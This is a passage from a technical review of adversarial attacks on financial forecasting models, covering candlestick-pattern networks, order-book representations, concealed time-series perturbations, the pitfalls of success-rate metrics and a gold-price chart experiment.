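Ma's indicator images have the same problem. Each of the 225 values in the matrix fills a block of about 17 by 17 identical pixels, so a real change in a value would change every pixel in its block by the same amount. A real change in a closing price would also change many of the 15 indicators at once, because most of them depend on the close.

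A researcher could avoid these problems by changing the prices and redrawing the chart at each attempt. But the drawing step moves marks by whole rows of pixels, so it gives no useful gradient, and the researcher would have to use some kind of trial and error instead of FGSM and PGD. Ma acknowledges that what "small" means depends on the stage at which a researcher applies the perturbation.

### What one per cent of a Gramian matrix is worth

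The 2020 candlestick attack changes each diagonal entry of the Gramian Angular Field by up to 1%, and the effect on a price depends heavily on where that price lies in the window. Since the entry for a scaled price x is 2x² − 1, multiplying it by a factor r gives the new scaled price:

x′ = √(r·x² + (1 − r)/2)

For r = 0.99, the results are:

| Scaled price x | Diagonal entry | Entry × 0.99 | New scaled price | Change, as share of the window's range |
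|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the lowest) | −1 | −0.99 | 0.071 | +7.1% |
| 0.25 | −0.875 | −0.866 | 0.259 | +0.9% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.495 | 0.502 | +0.25% |
| 0.707 | 0 | 0 | 0.707 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.614 | 0.898 | −0.17% |
| 1 (the highest) | 1 | 0.99 | 0.9975 | −0.25% |

The lowest price moves 28 times as far as the highest because x² is almost flat near zero, where a small change in the diagonal entry corresponds to a large change in x.

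Suppose euro-dollar prices span 0.0010 dollars over ten minutes and are quoted to five decimal places, so the smallest price step is 0.00001. The multiplication raises the lowest price by 0.00007, or seven steps, and lowers the highest price by 0.0000025, a quarter of a step, which rounding would erase.

The changes also accumulate, because the program goes back to the original matrix only after three rounds. Three multiplications by 0.99 raise the lowest price by 12% of the range, which can lift it above a neighbouring price and make a different bar the lowest in the window. If the software then rescales the altered series before encoding it, the new lowest price is set to 0 and the others shift.

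This unevenness makes it harder to compare candlestick patterns. The decisive bars of a morning star come at the end of a downtrend, near the window's lowest prices, where the attack makes its largest changes. An evening star's decisive bars come near the highest prices, where the changes are small. A fairer attack would change the scaled prices by equal amounts and then compute the matrix from the changed prices. For future work, Chen and colleagues instead suggest perturbing recent bars less than older ones.

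### Could the altered data exist?

Real price data obey rules that a limit on size doesn't capture:

- The high is at least as high as the open and the close, and the low is at least as low as both.
- Prices move in ticks, the smallest steps the exchange allows.
- Volumes are never negative.
- Technical indicators agree with the prices and volumes behind them.
- A price that appears in several overlapping windows is the same in all of them.
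- The levels of an order book are in order of price, and the best buy price is below the best sell price.

Most of the attacks enforce few of these rules. Ma requires only that pixels stay between black and white. The 2020 candlestick attack keeps the cells of the matrix consistent, but the published algorithm does not round prices to ticks or compare the high with the close.

Some inputs guarantee that an attack obeys the rule about highs and lows. Chen and Tsai's more accurate network received the close, the two shadows and the real body instead of the four prices. With those inputs the rule only requires that no shadow is negative. A value recovered from the diagonal can't fall below the smallest value in its original window, so the attack can't make a shadow negative.

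Chen and colleagues also want altered candlestick windows to keep their pattern. They select the windows that the network still classifies correctly, because they expect these to be more likely to obey the labelling rules. This check is weak because it relies on the network whose reliability is in question. The more obvious check would be to run the labelling rules again on the altered bars.

Gallagher and colleagues' program computes a separate perturbation for every window, even though each daily change can appear in up to 30 windows. It can therefore raise a particular day's change in one window and lower it in the next. Someone who tampered with a single stored price history would have to find one altered value for each day that worked in all the windows that include that day, which is harder. The reported damage probably overstates what such an attacker could do.

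Attacks that add valid orders to an order book can satisfy the rules by construction. Goldblum and colleagues' attacks do so because they change the quantities on offer but not the prices.

### Small orders that shift a whole order book

*Towards Robust Representations of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models* (Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2021) identifies a change that barely affects the market but greatly alters the model's input. Most order-book models receive each snapshot as a table with columns ordered by price level, starting with the best prices. The table leaves out price steps with no orders.

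In their example, the smallest price step is one cent and the table has five levels on each side. Someone places four orders of the smallest possible size, two on each side, at empty prices behind the best ones. The sell side changes as follows:

| Level | Sell price before | Sell price after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.02 | 10.02 |
| 2 | 10.04 | 10.03 (new order) |
| 3 | 10.05 | 10.04 |
| 4 | 10.07 | 10.05 |
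| 5 | 10.08 | 10.06 (new order) |

The best buy and sell prices stay the same, and so does their average, the mid-price. But the orders that were at level 2 are now at level 3, and the orders at 10.07 and 10.08 are no longer in the table. Each quantity moves with its price. The changes in all 20 entries add up to nearly 400, although the new orders have a total size of 4.

Wu and colleagues propose two alternatives, a moving-window table and a market-depth table. The moving-window table has one column for each price step within 20 steps of the mid-price, including empty ones, and records the quantity at each. An order at an empty price changes only one entry in each snapshot, from 0 to 1. The market-depth table records the running total of the same quantities, going outwards from the mid-price.

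They tested the three tables on five Helsinki stocks over ten trading days. The models predicted whether the mid-price would rise, fall or stay about the same. The researchers trained them on unaltered data and then filled empty price steps in the test data with orders of the smallest size. These are the accuracies before and after, with orders on both sides:

| Model | Level-based table | Moving window | Market depth |
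|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 52.98% → 49.40% | 59.57% → 59.57% | 54.24% → 54.24% |
| Simple neural network | 60.14% → 50.26% | 69.52% → 69.53% | 71.27% → 71.28% |
| LSTM | 70.74% → 57.79% | 75.15% → 75.15% | 77.46% → 77.47% |
| DeepLOB | 77.30% → 51.35% | not tested | not tested |
| Temporal convolutional network | not tested | 77.83% → 77.83% | 78.81% → 78.80% |

DeepLOB, a network designed for the level-based table, was the most accurate model on that table before the change and lost the most accuracy after it. Orders on the sell side alone reduced its accuracy to 69.02%, and orders on the buy side alone to 63.94%. Wu and colleagues think its convolutional layers are partly responsible. These layers apply the same filter across neighbouring columns, which makes sense only if the columns always have the same relation to each other. But the levels can be one price step apart or five.

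The losses are striking because the researchers didn't tailor the orders to the models. They applied the same rule to every input and used no gradients, so a deliberate search might do more damage with fewer orders.

The new tables appear immune in this test, which favours them because an order of size 1 is negligible next to the quantities they record. Wu and colleagues also ruled out orders that would change the mid-price, because such orders could change the correct answer. An order at a better price than the current best would move the mid-price and so shift the centre of both tables. They acknowledge that even a slight change in an order's price puts its quantity in a different column of the moving-window table, and they designed the market-depth table partly to reduce this effect. The test did not include attacks aimed at either table's specific weaknesses, so the results support using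 the tables but do not show that they are safe in general.

### Making perturbations plausible

Some researchers try to make the altered series look like a real one rather than only limiting the size of the change. They have mostly used standard datasets of heartbeats, gestures and electricity readings, so their results apply only loosely to prices.

One idea is to make the perturbation smooth. Pialla, Fawaz and colleagues proposed this in 2022, and two later teams tested their attack against their own. FGSM moves every point up or down by the same amount, and the result has abrupt steps wherever the direction changes. A smoothness penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring changes:

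|δ₂ − δ₁| + |δ₃ − δ₂| + … + |δₙ − δₙ₋₁|

The attack keeps this sum low while still trying to change the model's answer.

Gu and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that people notice slow shifts in level more easily than rapid jitter. Their attack therefore removes the slow components of the perturbation and concentrates on the short stretch of the series that best distinguishes one class from another. On heartbeat data, against one convolutional network, it succeeded 83.5% of the time with an average L2 norm of 10.3, compared with 80.4% and 14.3 for the smooth attack. Across all their tests, they report perturbations about 17% smaller at a similar success rate. They also score attacks by how much slow movement they contain, which favours their own attack because it removes slow movement by design. They judged visibility from such scores and sample plots and did not test it with viewers.

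Jitter may be harder to notice in prices than in heartbeat recordings because prices are already jagged, but it stands out more in returns. Raising one price by 0.02% and lowering the next by 0.02% changes the return between them by about 0.04 percentage points, which can be large for a one-minute return. A smooth perturbation of the same height spreads its effect over many returns.

Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, use a second network to judge plausibility. They train this detector to tell attacked series from unaltered ones, starting with strong attacks and moving on to weaker ones. The attack then tries to fool the classifier and the detector at the same time. Sokerin and colleagues score the damage to the classifier as 1 minus its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that is 1 for a perfect model, and they score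 concealment in the same way from the detector's F1. These are the averages over six datasets and four types of network:

| Attack | Damage to the classifier | Concealment from the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated FGSM | 0.861 | 0.239 |
| Smooth attack | 0.618 | 0.641 |
| Repeated FGSM plus detector, losses added | 0.744 | 0.878 |
| Repeated FGSM plus detector, harmonic mean of losses | 0.819 | 0.800 |

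Smoothness helped hide the attack but made it much weaker. Optimising the attack against the detector hid it better and weakened it less. However, the researchers trained the detector only on ordinary attacks, so a new detector trained on the concealed attacks might catch many of them. The method also worked poorly with an attack that tries random changes instead of following gradients, which is the kind the candlestick researchers use.

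Another approach measures how closely the altered series resembles other members of its original class. *TSFool* (2022) introduces a "camouflage coefficient" for this, where lower values mean better camouflage. On ten standard datasets, FGSM had a relative perturbation size of 37% and a coefficient of 1.08, while an optimisation-based attack by Carlini and Wagner had a size of 5% and a coefficient of 0.94. A perturbation about one-seventh the size was therefore only slightly better camouflaged.

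Similarity to a class makes sense for candlestick patterns, since all morning stars share a recognisable shape. It makes little sense for outcome labels because price windows that precede a rise look much like those that precede a fall, which is why forecasting is difficult. A series could also resemble both classes equally well and still contain impossible prices.

Generative methods train a network to produce the perturbation. *Targeted Manipulation* mentions earlier attempts to use them to produce more believable inputs. The main gain in *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) is speed, because the trained generator needs only one pass per input and no gradients from the target model. Its best fooling rates (the share of series whose predicted class changed) ranged from 18.5% to 97.3% across nine combinations of dataset and target model, compared with 11.3% to 98.9% for repeated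 FGSM.

The generated perturbations were sometimes smoother than those from repeated FGSM and sometimes easier to notice, and Baronov and colleagues leave better concealment to future work. Their perturbation budgets are also large, at 0.3 to 0.4 on normalised data. If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, and the closing prices in a window have a standard deviation of 1% of the price, a budget of 0.3 allows every price to move by 0.3%, which is fifteen times the change that Nehemya and colleagues needed.

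## What counts as a successful attack, class by class

An attack success rate of 64% can mean several things. Researchers may count changed predictions, wrong predictions or only the predictions the attacker wanted. They may divide by all attacked inputs or only by those the model classified correctly before the attack. These choices can nearly double the reported rate.

### Seven success rates from one attack

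Suppose a network sorts 300 windows of price bars into "morning star", "evening star" and "none", with 100 windows truly in each class. An attacker who wants a trading program to buy adds a perturbation meant to produce the answer "morning star". Assume for now that the altered windows still show whatever pattern they showed before. These invented counts give the network's answers before and after:

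| True class | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Morning star | 90 morning star, 2 none | 8 from none to morning star |
| Evening star | 30 evening star, 10 none | 40 from evening star to none, 20 from evening star to morning star |
| None | 40 none, 10 morning star | 50 from none to morning star |

All of the following are reasonable ways to score this attack:

| Measure | Count | Result |
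|---|---|---|
| Changed predictions | 118 of 300 | 39.3% |
| Wrong predictions after the attack | 132 of 300 | 44.0% |
| Right before and wrong after, among all windows | 110 of 300 | 36.7% |
| Right before and wrong after, among windows right before | 110 of 270 | 40.7% |
| Targeted fooling rate | 178 of 300 | 59.3% |
| Newly "morning star", among windows with another answer before | 78 of 200 | 39.0% |
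| Worst class (evening star): right before and wrong after | 60 of 90 | 66.7% |

The targeted fooling rate looks high partly because the network classified 100 of the windows as "morning star" before the attack, so the rate started at 33.3%. The perturbation also corrected eight of the predictions it changed.

The literature has not settled how to count inputs that the model gets wrong before any attack. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) requires a correct answer on the original input before anything counts as an adversarial example. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, count such inputs as successful attacks, because a perturbation of zero is enough. The choice affects 2% of inputs for a network with 98% accuracy, but 45% for a price forecaster with 55% accuracy.

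The averages also hide that no morning star lost its label, while two thirds of the correctly classified evening stars did. Of the evening stars that lost their label, forty became "none", which cancels a signal to sell, and twenty became "morning star", which replaces it with a signal to buy. The rate for one class counts both changes together, and only a source-to-target table, with a row for each original class and a column for each new answer, separates them.

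### The January 2020 candlestick study

*Explainable Deep Convolutional Candlestick Learner*, released in January 2020, gives a success rate for each pattern. It used one-minute euro-dollar bars, with 2010 to 2015 for training and 2016 and 2017 for testing. The first seven bars of each ten-bar window set the trend, and the last three form the pattern. The data include 1,500 windows for each of eight patterns and 3,000 with none of them. The network reached 90.0% accuracy.

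The researchers then attacked 1,500 GAF matrices per pattern with an earlier version of the random local search from their June 2020 follow-up. In this version, each round multiplies the diagonal entries by random numbers between 0.8 and 1.2, and the program returns to the original matrix after every ten rounds instead of every three. It records a success and stops as soon as the network misclassifies the matrix. Otherwise, it stops after 150 rounds.

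The pseudo-code seems to leave an entry unchanged if scaling would take it to 0.5 or above, or to −0.5 or below. The printed version lacks an "else", but this is the only reading that gives the limit a purpose. Only prices between about 43% and 90% of the way from the window's lowest value to its highest can then change. One round can shift such a price by up to 7% of the range, and ten rounds in the same direction can shift it by up to a quarter of the range. Both shifts are large compared with the 1% scaling in the follow-up.

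The success rates were:

| Label | Successes out of 1,500 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 631 | 42.1% |
| 2 | 972 | 64.8% |
| 3 | 1,079 | 71.9% |
| 4 | 1,319 | 87.9% |
| 5 | 602 | 40.1% |
| 6 | 932 | 62.1% |
| 7 | 953 | 63.5% |
| 8 | 1,238 | 82.5% |

The mean rate is 64.36%. With 1,500 windows per class, each rate has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so chance could explain the two-point gap between labels 1 and 5 but not the 48-point gap between labels 4 and 5. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because windows cut from the same stretch of minutes can overlap. The patterns might also rank differently for a second network with the same design but a different random start.

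The January study has no key that links label numbers to pattern names. It lists the patterns in a different order from Chen and Tsai, and the two papers disagree about one definition. Chen and Tsai put the shooting star among the patterns that mark a change from a fall to a rise, whereas the January study places it after an uptrend. Readers therefore can't tell which pattern was easiest to attack.

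The paper also doesn't report whether the network classified the attacked windows correctly before the attack. Some were probably misclassified, since 1,500 is the full number of windows per pattern. Counting those as successes would inflate the lowest success rates most. If 10% of each class were misclassified from the start and counted this way, the rate among correctly classified windows would be 33% instead of 40% for label 5, and 87% instead of 88% for label 4.

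### What 150 tries do to a success rate

The program counts a window as a success if any one of up to 150 altered versions fools the network. If a single random change does so with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If a network withstands 199 of every 200 random changes (p = 1/200), and an attack counts as successful when any of K = 150 independent random changes fools the network, the reported failure rate would be 53%.

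In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticise a comparison of two attacks on language models, in which one method scored 89% and the other 31%. The higher-scoring method had 392 attempts at each request, while the other had one. Over 392 attempts, a 1% chance of success per attempt grows to 98%, so the two scores can't show which method is more effective.

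The formula also works backwards. Assume that every window in a class is equally easy to flip and that all 150 tries are independent. The reported rates for the most and least vulnerable classes then imply these rates for other numbers of tries:

| Tries | Label 5 | Label 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 13% |
| 150 (reported) | 40.1% | 87.9% |
| 1,000 | 97% | over 99.9% |

Label 4 looks about four times as vulnerable as label 5 after ten tries, but after a thousand both look fully vulnerable and the gap between them almost disappears. The spread between classes in the January study therefore depends partly on the researchers' decision to stop at 150 tries.

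Both assumptions are too simple. The search consists of 15 separate walks from the original, each building up changes over ten rounds, and later steps in a walk are more likely to succeed because they are further from the original. Windows also differ in how easily they flip. If half of them flip once in 100 tries and the other half never do, the average is still one in 200, but 150 tries flip only 39% of the windows instead of 53%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in their experiments, where settings with nearly the same success rate on a single try had very different rates over 49 tries.

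A researcher could avoid much of the problem by recording the round in which each window first flips and plotting the share not yet flipped after each round. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends a similar curve showing the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly as the allowed perturbation size grows. The candlestick attack needs both curves, because its perturbations grow with the number of rounds since the last reset.

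### When "none" is the right answer

The January study shows four altered windows that call the usual meaning of "success" into question. In two former morning stars, the eighth and last bars have shrunk so much that the researchers describe the pattern as invisible. In two former evening stars, the ninth bar is now too large and the last too small. By the researchers' own account, the altered windows no longer show the patterns, so the network was correct if its new answer was "none".

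Muthukumar and colleagues define an adversarial input as an altered input that could occur, keeps its true label, and is misclassified by the model. The four windows do not keep their true labels, so they would not be adversarial under this definition, whatever the network's output.

The researchers, though, used the attack to explain the network, not to measure its error rate. For that purpose a high success rate is good, because it suggests that the network relies on the same features a trader does. Label 4's 87.9% might mean that the network follows the rules for that pattern closely or that its predictions are fragile, and the published figures don't show which.

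The broken patterns only weakly support the researchers' reading, because four examples out of more than 7,700 successes could be unrepresentative. Every round also scales all the diagonal entries and then rebuilds the rest of the matrix, so a success doesn't show which part the network relied on. A better test would alter only the last three bars in one run and only the first seven in another, then compare the results with how the rules classify each altered window.

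Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, work out how much harder an attack becomes when it must leave the truth alone. They call a perturbation consistent if it changes the model's answer but not the score on which the true label depends. For a linear model and a linear true rule, a consistent perturbation of L2 length ε exists only if:

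ε ≥ |ŵ·x| / ‖ŵ⊥‖

Here ŵ·x is the model's score for the input, and ŵ⊥ is the part of the model's weights in directions that have no effect on the true rule. The better the model has learned the rule, the smaller ŵ⊥ is and the larger the perturbation an attack needs.

An invented example shows how this applies to candlesticks. Let b be the amount by which the last bar exceeds the length that the rule demands, so that the pattern is present whenever b is zero or more. Let s be something irrelevant, such as the position of the first bar. The network's score is b + 0.2s, and it reports the pattern if the score is above zero. A window with b = 0.06 and s = 0.2 scores 0.1. The smallest changes that bring the score down to zero are:

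| What the attacker must preserve | Size of the change (L2) | b and s afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | −0.04 and 0.18 |
| The pattern | 0.21 | 0 and 0 |
| The exact value of b | 0.50 | 0.06 and −0.30 |

An attack that looks only for the smallest change finds the one in the top row, which removes the pattern, so the network correctly classifies the pattern as absent. Exposing a real mistake takes a change at least twice as large. The bottom row corresponds to Vilucchio and colleagues' strict condition, which is why they treat their measure as a lower limit on the errors that label-preserving attacks can cause. The ordinary measure, which allows any perturbation, is the upper limit.

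The opposite mistake is also possible. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes models so stable that they keep their answer after the true class has changed. An altered candlestick window can therefore end in one of four ways:

| | Network keeps its answer | Network changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern still present | Correct | Error: too sensitive |
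| Pattern gone | Error: too stable | Correct, if the new answer fits the altered bars |

The January study counts both outcomes in the right-hand column as successes. It leaves out the windows that lost their pattern while the network's prediction stayed the same, although these are errors too.

### Checking the label again

Rerunning the labelling rules on the altered bars would separate the four outcomes. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) does this in its experiments on artificial data, and counts an attack as successful only if the prediction changes but the recomputed true class stays the same.

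Candlestick researchers could check all 12,000 windows with a program, but people have to do the checking when no program can assign the labels. *EST-PRM* (2026) tests models that grade the steps of a mathematical argument. Three annotators, who did not know which attack had produced which text, checked whether 500 altered arguments were still valid. The researchers then dropped the invalid cases from their main analysis, which left 4,687 of 5,000.

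Chen and Tsai count a regression line as a trend only if its slope is above the 70th percentile of 50 other slopes in the same direction. The label depends partly on prices outside the window, so re-checking it requires the threshold that applied at the time.

The network never receives that threshold or the steepness of the trend, which the GAF removes. Two identical inputs can therefore have different labels, and no amount of training will let the network distinguish them. A tiny perturbation would change the label of some windows close to the threshold, and the network could not detect that change.

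### Which classes are weak without an attack

This may help explain why Chen and Tsai's network does worst on windows that show no pattern. Their real-price test set has 350 windows of each class, 3,150 in all. The network correctly classified between 88% and 98% of the windows in each pattern class but only 76% of those in the "none" class, and it labelled the other 24% as patterns.

Chen and Tsai consider this harmless as long as the network recognises the patterns themselves. That is doubtful because their test set, unlike a real market, contains as many hammers as windows with no pattern. If one window in 50 showed a pattern, then in 1,000 windows the network would find about 18 of the 20 real patterns and raise about 230 false alarms. An attacker who wants to trigger trades would start from "none" windows, which are plentiful. The January study attacked only windows showing one of the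 eight patterns, so it gives no success rate for attacks that start from "none" windows.

On real prices, Chen and Tsai's network mistook one pattern for another 103 times, and 74 of those mistakes were within two pairs of labels. This is likely because some patterns look alike. A hammer and a hanging man both have a small body and a long lower shadow, and the trend before them tells them apart. The hammer supposedly signals a rise and the hanging man a fall, so a trader would rather get the label "none" than the wrong one of the two.

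Image researchers have found that classes which resemble each other tend to be the easiest to attack. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) rated 22 image classifiers, all trained to resist attacks, by the size of perturbation that each class is guaranteed to withstand on average. In a test with ten kinds of object, "cat" had the lowest score in 13 of 17 models and "dog" in the other four. Because the training methods varied, the researchers attributed the weakness to the pictures. Two of the five models for a much larger set of classes had respectable average scores but at least one class with a score of zero.

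Shah and colleagues also found larger gaps between the strongest and weakest classes in models that were more robust overall. The weakest class's score is more informative than the gap, because a model can have a small gap and do poorly on every class. The ten-class model with the smallest gap scored 0.158 on its best class, lower than the 0.218 that the model with the largest gap scored on its worst.

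Their method for judging sampling error is useful here too, because it covers all classes at once. For eight success rates, each measured on 1,500 independent windows, it gives a margin of ±4.4 percentage points with 95% confidence. The highest and lowest rates in the January study are still far apart by this cautious standard. One trained network can't show whether the same patterns would be weak in other networks, as the cat class is.

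### Outcome labels

If an attacker changes only the model's copy of the data, as in the broker attack by Nehemya and colleagues, outcome labels stay the same, and some of the changed forecasts become correct. If a forecaster is right 55% of the time and a perturbation reverses 40% of its forecasts without regard to which are right, accuracy falls only to 51%, because nearly half of the reversals correct a wrong forecast. If the attacker knows the outcomes and reverses only correct forecasts, the same number of reversals reduces accuracy to 15%. FGSM and PGD use the true label in this way when they raise the loss for the correct class, so testing a forecaster with them assumes that the attacker already knows the outcome.

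An attack's measured success against a forecasting model can depend heavily on the metric. On expensive stocks, Nehemya and colleagues' attack scored 91% by the targeted fooling rate and 41% by an untargeted one. They define the untargeted rate as the proportion of inputs that the model misclassifies. But the models misclassified about 33% of unaltered inputs, and the reported rate for random noise is only 16%, so the rate probably counts changed predictions instead.

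Real orders are different because they can change the label. Suppose a share closes at $100.00 today and $100.05 tomorrow, which makes the label "up". An attacker who buys heavily just before today's close might push it to $100.10. If tomorrow's close is still $100.05, the label becomes "down", even though the attacker changed only the starting price. Heavy buying could also affect tomorrow's price. A simulation that adds orders to old data and keeps the old labels leaves out both effects.

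A forecaster can also be misled without being fragile. Outcomes are partly chance, so a model can at best estimate the probability of a rise from the prices it receives. Vilucchio and colleagues call a perturbation of such data consistent if it leaves that probability unchanged. A large fake price jump might well have changed the probability if it had been real, so a good model should respond to it. This explanation is much less convincing for a change of a few hundredths of a per cent.

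### What a per-class report should contain

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026), a study of models that compare satellite images, asks researchers to publish error counts and each class's performance on unaltered data alongside any overall score. For candlestick networks, a useful report would include:

- a key to the labels, and a table of the network's answers on unaltered windows
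- success rates over all windows and over those first classified correctly, with the counts behind them
- a source-to-target table that includes attacks on "none" windows
- the size of the perturbation, the number of tries, the rule for resets and the round in which each window first flipped
- the rule label of every altered window, whether or not the network changed its answer
- the rate for the worst class, with its sampling error, across several networks trained from different random starts

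The re-check is impossible for a forecaster, so the report should instead state whether the attack used the true outcome, how many wrong forecasts it corrected, and whether the altered prices could have affected the label.

Rechecking the labels could change which class looks weakest. In the invented example at the start, evening stars had the highest success rate, 60 of 90 (67%). Suppose that, under the labelling rules, 36 of the 40 evening stars the network now calls "none" have lost their pattern, and all other windows keep their labels. Without those 36 windows, the rate falls to 24 of 54 (44%). The weakest class is then "none", where the attack turned 50 of 90 correctly classified windows (56%) into false buy signals.

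## How much accuracy current models lose under small perturbations

The most detailed measurements for chart images come from Ma's 2026 study of gold prices. A perturbation of at most a quarter of a grey level made one network, which had been slightly better than chance, wrong on almost every day. But the networks had very little skill before the perturbation, so the size of the loss is hard to interpret. Other researchers have tested larger and more general models, though apparently not yet with adversarial attacks on price data.

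### The gold experiment

Ma used daily prices from the Shanghai Gold Exchange from September 2005 to August 2025. Each input covers 15 trading days, drawn as a price chart, as the indicator image described earlier, or as both. The network predicts whether the next day's close will be higher.

Ma split the data in time order because neighbouring windows share up to 14 of their 15 days, and a random split would put nearly identical images into the training and test data. Ma trained the networks on the earliest 70% of the data, used the next 15% to choose the best version of each, and tested on the latest 15%, leaving a gap of at least 20 trading days between the sets.

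One network is small, with three convolutional layers. The other is ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network pretrained on photographs. Ma trained each version eight times from different random seeds and averaged the results.

The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN count the correct "up" and "down" forecasts, and FP and FN count the wrong ones. The MCC is 1 if every forecast is right, 0 if the forecasts bear no relation to the outcomes, and −1 if every forecast is wrong. If a price rises on 140 of 280 days, and a model correctly forecasts 78 of the rises and 78 of the falls, its MCC is (78² − 62²) / 140² = 0.11 and its accuracy is 56%. When rises and falls are equally common in both the outcomes and the forecasts, accuracy is (1 + MCC) / 2. In a rising market the MCC is stricter than accuracy,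 because a model that forecasts "up" every day is often right but has an MCC of 0.

On the full data, the networks averaged an MCC of −0.002, no better than chance. Ma therefore kept only the windows followed by a move of at least 0.6%, reasoning that the direction of a tiny move is mostly noise. This left 1,989 of 4,839 windows, 279 of them in the test set.

The attacks change each pixel by at most a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of one grey level out of 255. These are the MCCs under PGD, the stronger of Ma's two attacks, for networks that see one image:

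| Network | Image | No attack | Quarter of a grey level | One grey level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Price chart | 0.109 | 0.054 | −0.088 |
| Small | Indicators | 0.079 | 0.024 | −0.186 |
| ResNet-18 | Price chart | 0.019 | −0.443 | −0.952 |
| ResNet-18 | Indicators | 0.082 | −0.999 | −1.000 |

If rises and falls are roughly balanced, the small network's accuracy on the price chart fell from about 55% to 46%. That is a net loss of 27 correct forecasts out of 155. ResNet-18 on the indicator image fell from 54% to practically zero at the smallest budget. An average of −0.999 over eight networks and 279 days corresponds to about one correct forecast in 2,232. (As noted earlier, such a perturbation would not survive being saved as an ordinary 8-bit image.)

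It isn't clear why ResNet-18 is so much more fragile than the small network. The number of weights can't be the reason, because the small network has more (roughly 14 million, nearly all in a single layer, against 11 million). Depth may matter, since each layer can amplify a small change in the one before. The indicator image may also contribute, although the small network was far more robust with the same kind of image. The image consists of flat grey blocks, so networks trained on it don't learn to ignore variation within a block.

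### How much skill there was to lose

With 279 test days, the standard error of an MCC near zero is about 1/√279, or 0.06. The small network's MCC of 0.109 is therefore less than two standard errors above zero. ResNet-18's MCC of 0.082 on indicators is about 1.4 standard errors above zero, and its MCC of 0.019 on charts is indistinguishable from chance.

Ma reports a spread of about 0.04 between seeds for the first two of these scores. This spread is not the margin of error, because all eight networks are scored on the same 279 days, and days that happen to suit one network will probably suit the others too. Averaging over seeds therefore reduces the sampling error only a little, perhaps to 0.05.

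The filter makes the predictions look more useful than they are, because nobody knows today whether tomorrow's move will exceed 0.6%. Ma states that the filter is only for offline testing. If a network were right 55% of the time on days that pass the filter and 50% on the rest, its overall accuracy would be about 52%.

Ma also chose the 0.6% threshold after seeing the networks' scores without an attack at six thresholds. Those scores vary erratically. On price charts, the small network scored −0.003 at a threshold of 0.4% and 0.109 at 0.6%. The average over all networks was 0.092 at 0.8% and only 0.030 at 1%. Ma attributes this to too much label noise at low thresholds and too little data at high ones. That is reasonable, but chance could account for much of the pattern. Plain logistic regression on the pixels of the price chart scored 0.116 at the 0.8% threshold, slightly better than either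 network.

The networks were also far too confident. The small network that was given both images assigned its forecasts an average probability of about 91%, but only about 56% were right.

None of this casts much doubt on the loss of accuracy, because the comparison uses the same days with and without the attack, so a lucky test period affects both scores. ResNet-18 is also fragile at the 0.8% threshold, where its MCC fell from 0.109 to −0.977 on price charts after a change of one grey level, and from 0.108 to −1 on indicators.

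The attack on the small network may be too weak, since its ten steps use the whole budget only if they all go in the same direction. Ma repeated the attack from random starting points, on small networks that see both images and with twice the largest main budget, and found no further damage. Ma takes this to mean that the loss rises in nearly a straight line, in which case the ten steps would go in the same direction and use the whole budget.

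The check is weaker evidence if it kept the same step size. Ten steps of a tenth of the budget can't move a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other, so many pixels that started on the wrong side would never have reached the limit. A run with larger steps would show whether this affected the result. The step size makes no difference for ResNet-18 on indicators, because there were no correct forecasts left to reverse.

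### Two images instead of one

Ma tried two ways of combining the two images to see whether a model can rely on one when someone tampers with the other. Early fusion stacks the images like the colour channels of a photograph and feeds them into a single network. Late fusion gives each image its own network and combines the results only in the final layer.

The table gives Matthews correlation coefficients (MCCs) under projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks. Its late-fusion networks were trained with an extra term that pushes their two halves to agree, but this term had no consistent effect on robustness.

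| Network | Attacked image | No attack | Quarter of a grey level | One grey level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, early fusion | Price chart | 0.089 | 0.030 | −0.104 |
| Small, early fusion | Indicators | 0.089 | 0.033 | −0.094 |
| Small, early fusion | Both | 0.089 | −0.014 | −0.317 |
| Small, late fusion | Price chart | 0.121 | 0.081 | −0.029 |
| Small, late fusion | Indicators | 0.121 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
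| Small, late fusion | Both | 0.121 | 0.071 | −0.072 |
| ResNet-18, late fusion | Price chart | 0.095 | −0.211 | −0.774 |
| ResNet-18, late fusion | Indicators | 0.095 | −0.959 | −1.000 |
| ResNet-18, late fusion | Both | 0.095 | −0.983 | −1.000 |

Late fusion helps because the final layer adds separate contributions from the chart and the indicators. An attacker who can change only the indicators can shift only their contribution, and the forecast changes only if that shift outweighs everything else. With early fusion, the layers mix the two images, so changing one can also affect how the network processes the other.

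Ma concludes that the untouched image still provides usable evidence. The small network's results only partly fit this conclusion. Attacking the indicators did little harm, but attacking the chart pushed the score below zero even though the indicators were intact. This network seems instead to have relied mainly on the chart, so the indicators mattered little whether or not they were altered.

When the attacker can change both images, the protection mostly disappears. The small late-fusion network lost 0.19, almost exactly the sum of its losses under the two separate attacks and about as much as the network that saw only the price chart. It still did better than early fusion, which lost 0.41. For ResNet-18, having a second image helped little against an attack on the indicators. A perturbation of a quarter of a grey level shifted the indicators' contribution enough to outweigh the intact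 chart on nearly every day, leaving about 2% of the forecasts correct.

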